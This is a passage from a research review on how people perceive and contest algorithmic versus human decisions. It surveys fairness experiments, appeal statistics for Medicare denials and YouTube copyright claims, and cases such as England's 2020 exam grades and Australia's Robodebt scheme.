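Treyger and colleagues also asked people who would do nothing why they would not act. In the hiring story, 60.7% of those who had read about humans thought the odds of success were low, compared with 43.9% of those who had read about AI. If appeals seem more hopeless against a machine, as Choi and Chao argue, one would expect the opposite. But the groups were small, and Treyger and colleagues warn against relying on these results.

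### What people object to

RAND's respondents judged faults that the researchers had listed, but Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) let people find their own in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They invited 19 people to a laboratory in Britain to think aloud about invented cases in which a computer had, for example, refused somebody a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. The title comes from a participant who objected that a decision took no account of the man's "actual ability, success or whatever". Another complained that there was no sense of negotiation. Several thought of circumstances that the system couldn't have had information about, such as a terminal illness that might have kept a borrower from repaying.

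A more accurate formula would meet only some of these complaints. People who object to being judged by what others did will still object, and people who wanted to negotiate still can't. Better explanations may not help much either. In an online experiment with 325 people, Binns and colleagues found that the style of explanation mostly made no difference to those who saw only one style. Another 65 people compared four styles for the same refusal. They thought the process less fair when the explanation described a similar customer who had turned out badly than when it listed what would have changed the decision.

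Not every laboratory participant was indignant. One found the questions about fairness hard to answer because a computer only does what somebody has told it to do. That person sounds much more like the opposing view's resigned applicant than like someone about to complain. Binns and colleagues also had no human decisions for comparison, and people say bitter things about human loan officers too.

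Newman, Fast and Harmon compared decisions by managers and algorithms in their 2020 article *When eliminating bias isn't fair*. They accept that algorithms may remove human bias, but argue that employees think algorithms also ignore what can't be quantified. In the first study, 199 working adults read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. They rated the decisions 4.92 out of 7 for fairness when managers had chosen the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm had. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 against 6. But they also thought it gave less consideration to leadership, attitude and potential, and this accounted for part of the difference in fairness ratings. That difference did not vary significantly between layoffs and promotions, which doesn't fit well with Choi and Chao's claim that AI seems fairer when the news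 is bad.

The second study used a more realistic setting and found a much smaller effect. Newman and colleagues told 1,654 employees of a large private university about a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The employees knew that changes to personnel policy were coming, so the proposal was believable. On a seven-point scale, they rated an algorithm 3.35 for fairness and a human resources team 3.52. Emphasising hours worked and similar figures, instead of qualities such as leadership, lowered the rating by 0.28 points, slightly more than using an algorithm did. Some of the resentment towards algorithms may therefore be resentment at being scored, which people would also feel if a manager did the scoring. The difference of 0.17 points between the algorithm and the human team is also hardly enough to predict that many employees would appeal.

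Job applicants seem to share the employees' doubts. In four online studies, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues found that people acting as applicants considered recruitment by algorithm less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not an algorithm helped the humans.

### Trust after a visible mistake

All of these participants reacted to a description, but people in a University of Toronto study saw the decision-maker's individual predictions. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants one at a time, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. About half the participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the rest read that a statistical model had. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid. Four of the ten predictions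 were wrong, and all four were predictions that an applicant would not repay when that person had paid on time.

Participants rated predictions as 0.33 standard deviations less fair when they were labelled as the model's rather than the analyst's, even though the predictions were the same. They also rated the model's predictions as less accurate and harder to understand, although they had seen the same information about each applicant under either label. Of the open comments that Mok and colleagues could classify, a quarter of those about the analyst contained praise, compared with 6% of those about the model.

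Before the first mistake, participants rated the model and the analyst about equally. The difference appeared afterwards, so a general dislike of algorithms can't fully explain it.

Mok and colleagues also varied who suffered from the mistakes. Some participants saw wrong predictions for two men and two women, and others saw them for four women. The first mistake reduced the model's perceived fairness more than the analyst's when all the mistakes affected women, but not significantly more when they were split evenly. This is hard to reconcile with the outrage deficit. However, one wrongly rejected woman is weak evidence of a pattern, so it isn't clear that participants were reacting to bias.

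*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (2022) is further evidence against the outrage deficit. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson report that across four studies with 1,252 people, participants saw more sexist motivation behind a discriminatory act by an algorithm than behind the same act by a human. Bigman also led the research that found less outrage at algorithms, so rivalry between teams can't explain the conflicting results. The later work is a conference poster, and more published evidence still supports the outrage deficit, but the direction of the effect looks less settled than it did.

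The idea that people are especially unforgiving of a machine's mistakes comes from earlier research on forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money from accurate predictions. In most of them, participants used application details to predict how well former business students had done. Before the paid rounds, some watched a statistical model make predictions and saw the correct answers, some made practice predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model's predictions or on a human's, either their own or someone else's.

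The model outperformed the humans in all five studies. Yet people who had watched it perform were less confident in it and less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who forgives himself for choosing a bad route but stops trusting a satnav that does the same.

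Choosing a forecaster is very different from disputing a refusal, and the predictions in these studies were not about the participants. More important, participants in both experiments saw the right answer. When a lender turns someone down, neither the lender nor the applicant finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The Toronto participants treated the model and the analyst alike until they saw a mistake. If real applicants do the same, they will not challenge a machine more often than a human when its errors stay hidden, even if they would judge it harshly if they knew.

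Trust in AI's accuracy could still decline as more people hear about its failures, even if each applicant learns little from their own case. RAND's respondents became more sceptical with each AI refusal they read about. Among those who had read about none, 55.7% thought humans were more accurate than AI in general, compared with 77.6% after two.

### England's exam grades in 2020

One morning in the summer of 2020, many people learned of exam grades that they thought an algorithm had got wrong. The British government had cancelled that year's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. The estimates were well above earlier years' results, so Ofqual used a statistical model to lower them. For larger classes, the model calculated a spread of grades from the school's past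 results and the students' earlier attainment, then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools because they have more small classes.

When students received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students gathered in London and other cities, chanted against the algorithm and called for the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, to resign. On 17 August the government and Ofqual agreed to give students their teacher's estimate, or the model's grade if that was higher.

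Ofqual had presented the model as a way to treat schools consistently, which is the sort of impartiality that supposedly discourages people from contesting decisions. Students contested their grades anyway, probably because of the information available to them. Each could find out from their school what grade their teachers had submitted and compare that human judgement with the machine's, which the Finnish borrower could not do. Classmates got their results together and could compare them, and a head teacher could see at once that a whole year group's grades had dropped. Ofqual had published its method, so journalists could explain how a strong student at a school with weak past results might lose a grade because of pupils who had left years before. The Scottish government had also abandoned a similar scheme two days before the English results came out, which showed that protest could work.

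Teachers' estimates were generous overall, so a grade below the estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, but it gave students a reason to object. The protests show how readily people will challenge a machine when they have something to compare it with, but they don't show how many of its grades were wrong.

It is also unclear whether officials who lowered the same grades by hand would have faced less of a backlash, and they might have faced more. The students could blame a minister as well as the algorithm, and the outrage research suggests that people are angrier at an algorithm when they can see who is to blame for it. But the students had no usable way to appeal, because under the original rules only schools could do so, and a teacher's higher estimate was not in itself a ground for appeal.

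## The case that practical obstacles matter more than beliefs

England's students could protest together, but most people refused by software are on their own. They may not know that a decision was made, may know the outcome but not the reasons, or may know both but expect a complaint to fail. People in any of these positions are unlikely to appeal, whether or not they consider the software impartial.

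On this view, the experiments on both sides measure a real effect, but practical obstacles usually stop people before it can matter. Participants learned the outcome at once, usually knew who had decided it, and didn't have to find a form. Describing the decision-maker as an AI changed some people's opinions, but nobody can respond to a decision letter that never arrives. If this is right, appeals should be rare wherever they take a lot of work, including where humans decide.

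### Five ways a challenge can fail

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) sorts the obstacles into five types, all of them features of institutions. Any of them can block a challenge, even from someone who is certain the decision is wrong.

The most familiar obstacle is *opacity*, in which the person doesn't know why the decision went against them. Svea Ekonomi put the Finnish borrower in this position when it first told him it owed him no reasons. A less obvious obstacle is *explanation without evidence*. A lender tells an applicant that her credit history is insufficient, and she understands the reason but can't check whether the lender read her file correctly or treated similar applicants the same way. Stewart argues that lawmakers and researchers have focused mostly on explanations and so have not addressed this problem.

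In *evidence without forum*, a platform removes a post and tells the user which post and when, but offers no way to object. In *forum without standards*, the platform has a review panel but publishes no criteria, so the user can't tell which arguments would succeed and the reviewers can decide as they like. In *standards without remedies*, a challenge succeeds but changes nothing, as when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record. Bismillah Bee came close to this in Telangana, where she won the argument about the car but didn't get the food card.

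The list starts with someone who already knows about the decision, so it doesn't cover the Telangana families whose cards the state cancelled without notice. It also omits lack of time or money, and fear of making things worse.

Stewart also coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Among those that had ended, people who never obtained evidence about the system won 1 of 11 cases, and people who obtained partial evidence won 56 of 58. Stewart warns against concluding from this that evidence wins cases. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart also did all the coding alone, and counted a dispute as having partial evidence if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, which means they already had much of a case.

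The people affected lost all four disputes in which an organisation gave a detailed explanation but they never got evidence they could test. This does support the distinction between explanation and evidence. The one success without such evidence came in California in 2021, when the state's unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts of claimants after a public outcry and pressure from legislators. As in England, pressure from many people achieved what an individual appeal could not.

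### People who tried

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about how platforms moderate content. Some platforms had no review process. Where one existed, many of the 230 users who appealed ran into trouble. They often could not find instructions for starting an appeal, and some complained that they never got a reply. The high share who appealed may not be typical, because Myers West recruited through a website that collected reports of removals, and its visitors are probably more willing than most to complain.

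Being able to appeal may not feel like much of an improvement either. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested this in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), an online experiment in which participants faced an unfavourable moderation decision and only some could appeal, in one of several ways. No form of appeal made the process seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or made participants feel more in control. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision, but also to the system's inconsistency, the purpose of moderation and the idea of automating it. A reviewer who can only restore a post or leave it down can't address most of these objections.

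In a second study, *Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro and other colleagues held design workshops with members of communities that had trouble with moderation. In their designs, the participants asked for better communication, more compassion and more representation of people like themselves. They wanted a different relationship with the platform, and a better appeal form would provide only part of that.

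Lyons and colleagues studied the institutional side by analysing 65 written submissions on the Australian government's proposed AI ethics principles, mostly from academics and businesses. The writers agreed that the ability to contest decisions protects individuals but disagreed about what it involves, and they generally expected the procedures used for human decisions to work for algorithmic ones too. Lyons and colleagues point out that many of the people most likely to be harmed were not represented. The submissions therefore show how organisations imagine a challenge, which can be quite different from what a claimant goes through.

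American patients' experiences give a more realistic picture of the practical obstacles. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, runs a helpline for people covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. In *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, the group reports that questions about denials made up nearly a third of calls in the previous year. Some callers don't know how to begin an appeal, and others can't wait for the result. Appeals over admission to a nursing facility took about six days, and 17% of patients waited ten days or more. Because people call a helpline when they are in difficulty, the calls can't show how common these problems are, but a patient who has to leave hospital before the ruling arrives can't do much with it.

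### How few people appeal

The largest published counts come from YouTube and from American health insurance. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives YouTube's latest totals. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses what private Medicare insurers report to the government when they refuse to approve treatment in advance. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) looked separately at nursing facilities in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*.

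| Decisions | Share people challenged | Share of challenges that succeeded | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube copyright claims, 2025 | 0.51% | 67% | Almost entirely automated |
| Private Medicare plans, treatment denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | Extent unknown |
| Private Medicare plans, nursing-facility denials, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | Disputed at the largest contractor |
| Traditional Medicare, treatment denials, 2022 | 6.4% | 29% | Extent unknown |

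YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with files supplied by copyright owners. When it finds a match, it automatically takes the action the owner chose in advance. In over 90% of claims, the video stays up and the owner takes the advertising revenue. Many uploaders weren't earning anything from their videos and lose nothing, so much of the lack of disputes can be explained without either obstacles or trust in machines.

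Uploaders who do object take a risk. The copyright owner, not YouTube, rules on the dispute first. If the uploader appeals after a rejection, the owner can demand the video's removal, which can put a strike on the channel, and three strikes can end it. TorrentFreak reports that uploaders who appealed after losing the first round won 75% of the time. YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader when the owner withdraws the claim or doesn't answer in time, so the 67% who won the first round didn't all persuade the owner.

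Medicare is harder to classify because insurers don't publish how many of their denials come from software. NaviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, handled half of the nursing-facility requests that HHS OIG studied. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves, and the insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. NaviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how much care a patient will need. A spokesperson told STAT reporters Ross and Herman that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations", but patients' families allege in a *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth used it to override doctors.

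According to Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024), majority staff on a Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose each year while it was introducing automated processes, though that doesn't show what the software decided. In March 2026, a federal court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm, Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026) reports. The families had sued in 2023, so they waited more than two years for an order to produce the evidence that would show whether a machine had made the decision at all.

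Appeals were also rare in traditional Medicare, as the obstacles view predicts, though its figures aren't directly comparable because it requires approval for a different and much shorter list of services. In private plans, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. Insurers may have automated a good deal in that time, but if so, appeals still became more common.

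Patients' opinions of machines may also matter less here than in the experiments because HHS OIG's figure combines appeals by patients with appeals by their doctors and hospitals. A hospital employee who files such appeals every week presumably knows which denials insurers tend to reverse, and doesn't need an opinion on whether algorithms are impartial.

European lawmakers have tried to remove several of these obstacles for users of online platforms. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must generally give reasons and disclose whether it used automation. All but the smallest platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months afterward, and they may not use software alone to decide those complaints. These rules address opacity and the lack of anywhere to appeal, but a user may still have no way to test the platform's stated reason.

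### Why winners can't stand in for everyone else

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". This figure appears to be based on appeals. KERO's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care* reports that more than 90% of patients who appealed the tool's denials won. But that is the overturn rate among patients who appealed, who differ from those who didn't. Patients are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, or a doctor who will argue for them or can supply a missing document. If a new document settles the appeal, the original denial may even have been reasonable given the information the insurer had.

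The appeals procedure also affects how often denials are reversed. When a private Medicare plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the plan has a reason to reverse the denial before that happens. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest of these plans reversed 67% of appealed denials. The rates were lower for two types of plan that have no automatic outside review, at 47% in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal insurance marketplace.

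A little arithmetic shows how much an overturn rate leaves open. Suppose that people appeal a share *a* of denials, that reviewers reverse a share *v* of those, and that the reviewers are always right. Then the share of all denials that were wrong lies somewhere in this range:

*a* × *v* ≤ share wrong ≤ *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*)

For private Medicare plans in 2024, 11.5% of denials were appealed (*a*) and 80.7% of those were overturned (*v*). The error rate could therefore be anything from about 9%, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, to about 98%, if every one of them was wrong.

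Narrowing the range requires examining denials that nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* examined a random sample of 250 denials, appealed or not, that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors reviewed the files, and the report estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

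The 80% success rate on appeal and the 13% error rate can both be correct. Out of every 100 denials in 2019, people appealed about 7.5 and won about 6. If all 6 were among the 13 that met the rules, the other 7 wrong denials were among the 92.5 that nobody appealed, an error rate of about 8%. If all 6 appeals instead succeeded because of new documents, and none of the original denials broke the rules, all 13 wrong denials went unappealed and the rate is about 14%. Both estimates assume that the week in June was typical of the year. Even so, the error rate among unappealed denials was probably far below 80%, though also far from negligible. An 8% error rate among the unappealed denials in 2024 would mean about 290,000 wrong denials.

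The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* also alleges that UnitedHealth counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. HHS OIG later found that 18% of nursing-facility denials across 19 insurers were appealed. The two rates may have different denominators, but combining a 90% error rate with a 0.2% appeal rate gives far more hidden errors than the better data support.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme put the same obstacles in front of several hundred thousand people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023. From 2015, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, often a whole year. When the government had no better data, it divided the total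 earnings evenly among the fortnights.

Averaging a year's income over 26 fortnights usually gave the wrong result for people with irregular work. For example, a woman might earn 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, lose her job, and truthfully report no earnings while on benefits in the second half. The average makes it appear that she earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so she seems to have concealed 13,000 dollars. From 2016, the agency automated most of the process. Its system sent letters about such discrepancies and calculated a debt from the average if the recipient didn't reply or couldn't produce better evidence.

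Recipients therefore had to disprove debts the agency had not established. They needed bank statements or payslips that could be years old, and the employers that issued the payslips had sometimes closed. The letters didn't clearly explain the averaging, so many people didn't know what they needed to disprove. Some didn't get the letters. Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman, learned of her supposed debt when the government took her tax refund. Private debt collectors pursued other recipients.

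When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. So about 88% had paid at least part of a debt they didn't owe, although the government took some of this money out of benefits or refunds without waiting for people to agree.

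Some people contested their debts and won, but the scheme continued. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't use the decision. Madeleine Masterton then went to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The agency recalculated her debt as zero, so no judge had to rule on whether averaging was lawful. Amato's case followed, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no proper basis. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging didn't fit the legislation.

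In Finland, one challenge was enough to stop a defective method, but Robodebt's officials could treat each successful challenge as applying only to that person's case. A published ruling might have helped more than additional appeals.

### Why belief could still matter

Robodebt can't show that the recipients' beliefs were unimportant. A person who had lost her payslips couldn't check the agency's figure, and might well also have assumed that a government computer had got it right. The payment records don't distinguish people who paid because they believed they owed the money from people who paid because they were frightened or worn out. Those who argue that obstacles matter more count expecting no remedy as an obstacle, but it is also a belief, even when people hold it because their letters have long gone unanswered.

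Obstacles also don't make the effect of belief proportionally smaller. Even if forms and deadlines stop nine in ten would-be challengers, trust that puts off a fifth of them beforehand still means the overseer receives about a fifth fewer challenges. Difficult procedures might even enlarge the effect. Someone who is fairly sure she is right may fill in a one-page form, but will search for five years of payslips only if she is certain, so a little more trust in the AI could be enough to make her give up. But if almost nobody can get through, people's beliefs hardly change the number of challenges.

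Appeal rates vary a lot among people who face the same formal procedure. Private Medicare plans all operate under federal appeal rules, yet KFF found that in 2024 people appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. Something other than the procedure affects who appeals, but it doesn't have to be people's opinion of software. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, whose doctors may be less inclined to fight its decisions.

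YouTube's figures come closer to isolating the effect of belief, because uploaders use the same process to dispute Content ID claims whether copyright owners made them by hand or software made them automatically. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of the manual claims and 0.54% of the automated ones. Uploaders may trust software more than they trust a record company's staff. But manual claims could also be wrong twice as often, since owners presumably make them where the software has found no clear match.

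## Does thinking a machine unbiased mean thinking it right?

Seeing a machine as impartial stops someone with a good case from contesting a refusal only if they conclude that, because nobody was against them, the refusal was right. Many people don't draw that conclusion. In RAND's survey, most respondents with an opinion thought AI was less biased than humans, and most also thought it was less accurate. RAND asked about bias and accuracy separately, but much of the other research doesn't.

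### Three beliefs and the complaints they block

Questionnaires often ask people whether a machine is fair or objective. Those who say yes may believe that it is impartial, that it is accurate, or that it takes account of the individual, including circumstances no form asks about. Each belief removes a different reason to contest a decision.

| People who believe that the system | have less reason to complain that | but may still complain that |
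|---|---|---|
| favours nobody | it was prejudiced against them | it used the wrong facts or ignored unusual circumstances |
| usually gets the result right | it made a mistake | it applied a rule they reject |
| takes account of the individual | it overlooked something about them | it knew the facts and held the wrong ones against them |

Someone who thinks a system is impartial but error-prone may even have a stronger appeal than someone who suspects an official of hostility, because a factual mistake, like the one about Bismillah Bee's car in Telangana, is usually easier to prove than a motive.

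Believing that a system is accurate probably deters more people from appealing than believing it is impartial, but it is a weaker reason not to appeal than it seems. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay, and that a lender's software correctly judges 95% of those who would and 95% of those who wouldn't. It refuses 95 of the 100 who wouldn't repay and 45 of the 900 who would, so nearly a third of its 140 refusals are wrong (45 ÷ 140 = 32%). A refused applicant who knows only that the software is usually right would be rash to conclude that an appeal is pointless.

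Few people seem to believe that machines take account of the individual. The employees in Newman and colleagues' research doubted it, and Lavanchy and colleagues suggest that job applicants resist algorithms because they expect them to miss what is unique about each candidate. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that it is a mistake to think machines decide like humans but without the bias. They say automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. Choi and Chao point out that making no subjective judgements can raise or lower a machine's reputation, because some people see it as objective and others as blind to circumstances.

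### Preferring a machine to a prejudiced person

In their first study, Claudy and colleagues asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager made the decision and one where an AI program did. On a scale from −10 (the manager would be more impartial) to +10 (the AI would be), the average answer was 4.18. Yet 76.7% wanted the manager to decide about them. They also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. Impartiality is a drawback for an applicant who hopes to be liked, and one participant complained that "the machine doesn't take into account my charm".

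People were more likely to choose a program when they had reason to fear a human's bias. In the second study, 369 people chose between a biased human and a program in cases about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. When the human was biased in their favour, 63% chose the human, but only 19% did when the bias was against them. When they didn't know which way the bias went, 63% chose the program. The descriptions of the program explain some of this. In the admissions case, participants read that it identified the best students and looked only at their academic qualifications, so they were told it was accurate as well as impartial.

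The third study made no such promise and found a weaker effect. Its 318 participants imagined being retail managers who had applied for a new post. Among those whose profession respected them, 19.3% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41.4% of those whose profession looked down on them. Most people who expected to be looked down on still chose the human interviewer.

Claudy and colleagues also use "impartial" broadly. In their theory, accurate information and the possibility of correction help make a procedure impartial. Participants asked which procedure was more impartial may have understood the word more narrowly.

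Women who expect prejudice from men have a similar reason to choose a machine. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) reports three online studies with 1,107 Americans, 528 of them women. Participants said whether they wanted an algorithm or a human to evaluate them, and the human's sex varied at random. In Study 1, unemployed people could earn 50 cents if their evaluator rated their job prospects above another participant's. Participants in Study 2 imagined applying for their dream job, and those in Study 3 for a role in a new unit of their own company.

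| Preference for the algorithm | Women, when the human was a man | Women, when the human was a woman | Men, when the human was a woman | Men, when the human was a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (share choosing it) | 66% | 39% | 71% | 60% |
| Study 2 (share choosing it) | 46% | 25% | 36% | 26% |
| Study 3 (average on a scale of 1 to 7) | 3.52 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.66 |

The difference among women was significant in every study, though only just in Study 3 (p = .0498). In Study 2 it was not significant until Pethig and Kroenung recruited another 200 people. Men also favoured the algorithm more when the human was a woman, but the differences were smaller and none was significant. In both imagined cases, women on the whole still preferred a man to the algorithm. They preferred the algorithm only in Study 1, where money was at stake.

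Pethig and Kroenung think women choose the algorithm because they see it as more objective than a man. To test this, they asked participants in Study 3 how far they expected each evaluator to be logical, be rational and consider all the facts objectively. On an 11-point scale, women rated the algorithm 0.27 points below a female manager and 0.60 points above a male one. The difference from the male manager narrowly missed significance (p = .061), as did the test of whether it explained women's preference for the algorithm. None of the questions mentioned prejudice, so a high rating could reflect trust in the algorithm's thoroughness as easily as trust in its neutrality.

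Some people do connect impartiality with accuracy. *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) reports seven studies on why people expect algorithms to discriminate less than humans. Participants thought algorithms were more accurate and less emotional. They were also more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might face discrimination. According to Choi and Chao, this preference disappeared once participants learned that algorithms train on earlier human judgements.

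Most of RAND's respondents thought AI less biased but less accurate, which seems to contradict Jago and Laurin. Perhaps the two groups had different mistakes in mind. People could easily believe both that software is accurate because an applicant's accent doesn't affect its decisions, and that it is inaccurate because it rejects a good engineer with an unusual CV.

A woman who chooses an algorithm to avoid a prejudiced man hasn't agreed to accept whatever it decides. Neither Claudy and colleagues nor Pethig and Kroenung told participants that the algorithm had rejected them.

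### How people rate the decisions they get

In Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan's *Ruled by robots*, a 2022 working paper that *Public Choice* published in 2024, players earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle. They then chose whether a human or an algorithm should divide the tokens between two players, and received the resulting decision. The algorithm followed patterns in what about 500 survey respondents had considered fair.

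In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, players chose the algorithm over a human judge about 63% of the time. To create a chance of favouritism, the researchers told some players and judges which of two paintings, a Klee or a Kandinsky, each of them preferred. This had almost no effect on how often players chose the algorithm, which was 63.4% of the time when the judge's taste might have helped them and 64.6% when it might have hurt them. Fear of bias therefore doesn't seem to explain why they wanted the algorithm, although different tastes in paintings are a much weaker reason to expect bias than a difference of sex or race.

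Players were then slightly less happy with the algorithm's decisions. Within the groups that could choose, players rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on seven-point scales of both fairness and satisfaction. Across all the groups, the satisfaction gap was 0.17 points, which was only marginally significant, and the fairness gap was not significant.

Players had a far stronger dislike of decisions that followed no recognisable principle, such as redistributing tokens earned by effort but not those won by luck. These decisions lowered the fairness rating by 1.38 points. They made up 12% of the algorithm's decisions, compared with 5% of those made by humans, because the algorithm dealt with each kind of token separately. Players could still find the algorithm's reasoning unfair even though it favoured no one.

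*AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which lecturers at a German university told students that either the lecturers or an AI had assigned their course topics. In fact, the same matching procedure had assigned them all. Among the 329 students analysed, the supposed decision-maker made no difference to ratings of fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage. The fairness data were about five times as likely if the supposed decision-maker had no effect as if it had one. Telling students that the process was fair made no difference either.

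Students who liked their topics gave much better ratings. But Esch and colleagues asked students how favourable the outcome was only after the allocation, so their opinions of the process may have influenced their answers. A dull topic is also a small loss compared with a refused benefit, and people might care more about who made the decision when the result is very bad.

How a decision turns out can also affect whether people think it was biased. In *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions, participants saw an officer's decision as roughly equally unbiased whether or not it relied on an algorithm, but as less biased when it turned out well. If refused applicants reason the same way, those who can see that a machine got their case wrong will start to doubt its neutrality too. Its reputation for impartiality would then mostly deter challenges from people who can't tell whether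 it was wrong.

### Taking advice and accepting a verdict

The idea that people defer to algorithms owes much to research on advice, especially Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then had a chance to revise the estimate. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

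If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163 and changes the guess to 153, the weight on advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. Ignoring the advice gives 0%, and adopting it completely gives 100%.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, which was one pound off. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, and those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. The pattern was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% and 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to trust the algorithm less.

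How much weight people give to advice is evidence of how accurate they think it is. The man in the photograph gains nothing from a high or low guess, so nobody has a reason to worry about favouritism. The participants also wanted the correct answer, whereas a refused applicant wants the loan. They could move part of the way towards the advice, but an applicant can't partly accept a refusal. The applicant also knows things about her own life that the lender doesn't, while the participants knew nothing special about the man in the photograph.

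Two of Logg and colleagues' later experiments suggest that people defer less when they have a judgement of their own to defend. In one, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus: 88% preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but 66% preferred it to their own. In the other, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who had received the same advice from an algorithm. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports other researchers' suggestion that people welcome algorithms in decisions for others but resist them in decisions for themselves.

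That can't be the whole explanation, because *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers preferred to have an algorithm make a range of decisions about them. In the study, as described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, about 4,000 people considered a gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. They learned how costly, fast and accurate the human and the algorithm were, then chose whether to keep the decision-maker they had been given. Cost, speed and accuracy strongly affected their choices, so people may want an algorithm for reasons unrelated to prejudice. But *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between humans and algorithms across diverse settings. When they learned more about the algorithm, many moved towards it, but many others didn't.

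Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, reviews the wider research and finds the same lack of agreement. Early studies consistently found aversion, while later ones found mixed results, no effect or appreciation. Antoniou separates two possible sources of aversion. People may expect worse work from a machine, or they may dislike using one however good it is. The expectation matters most when people can't judge the work itself. In simplified form:

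expected quality = *w* × quality suggested by the evidence + (1 − *w*) × quality expected from that kind of worker

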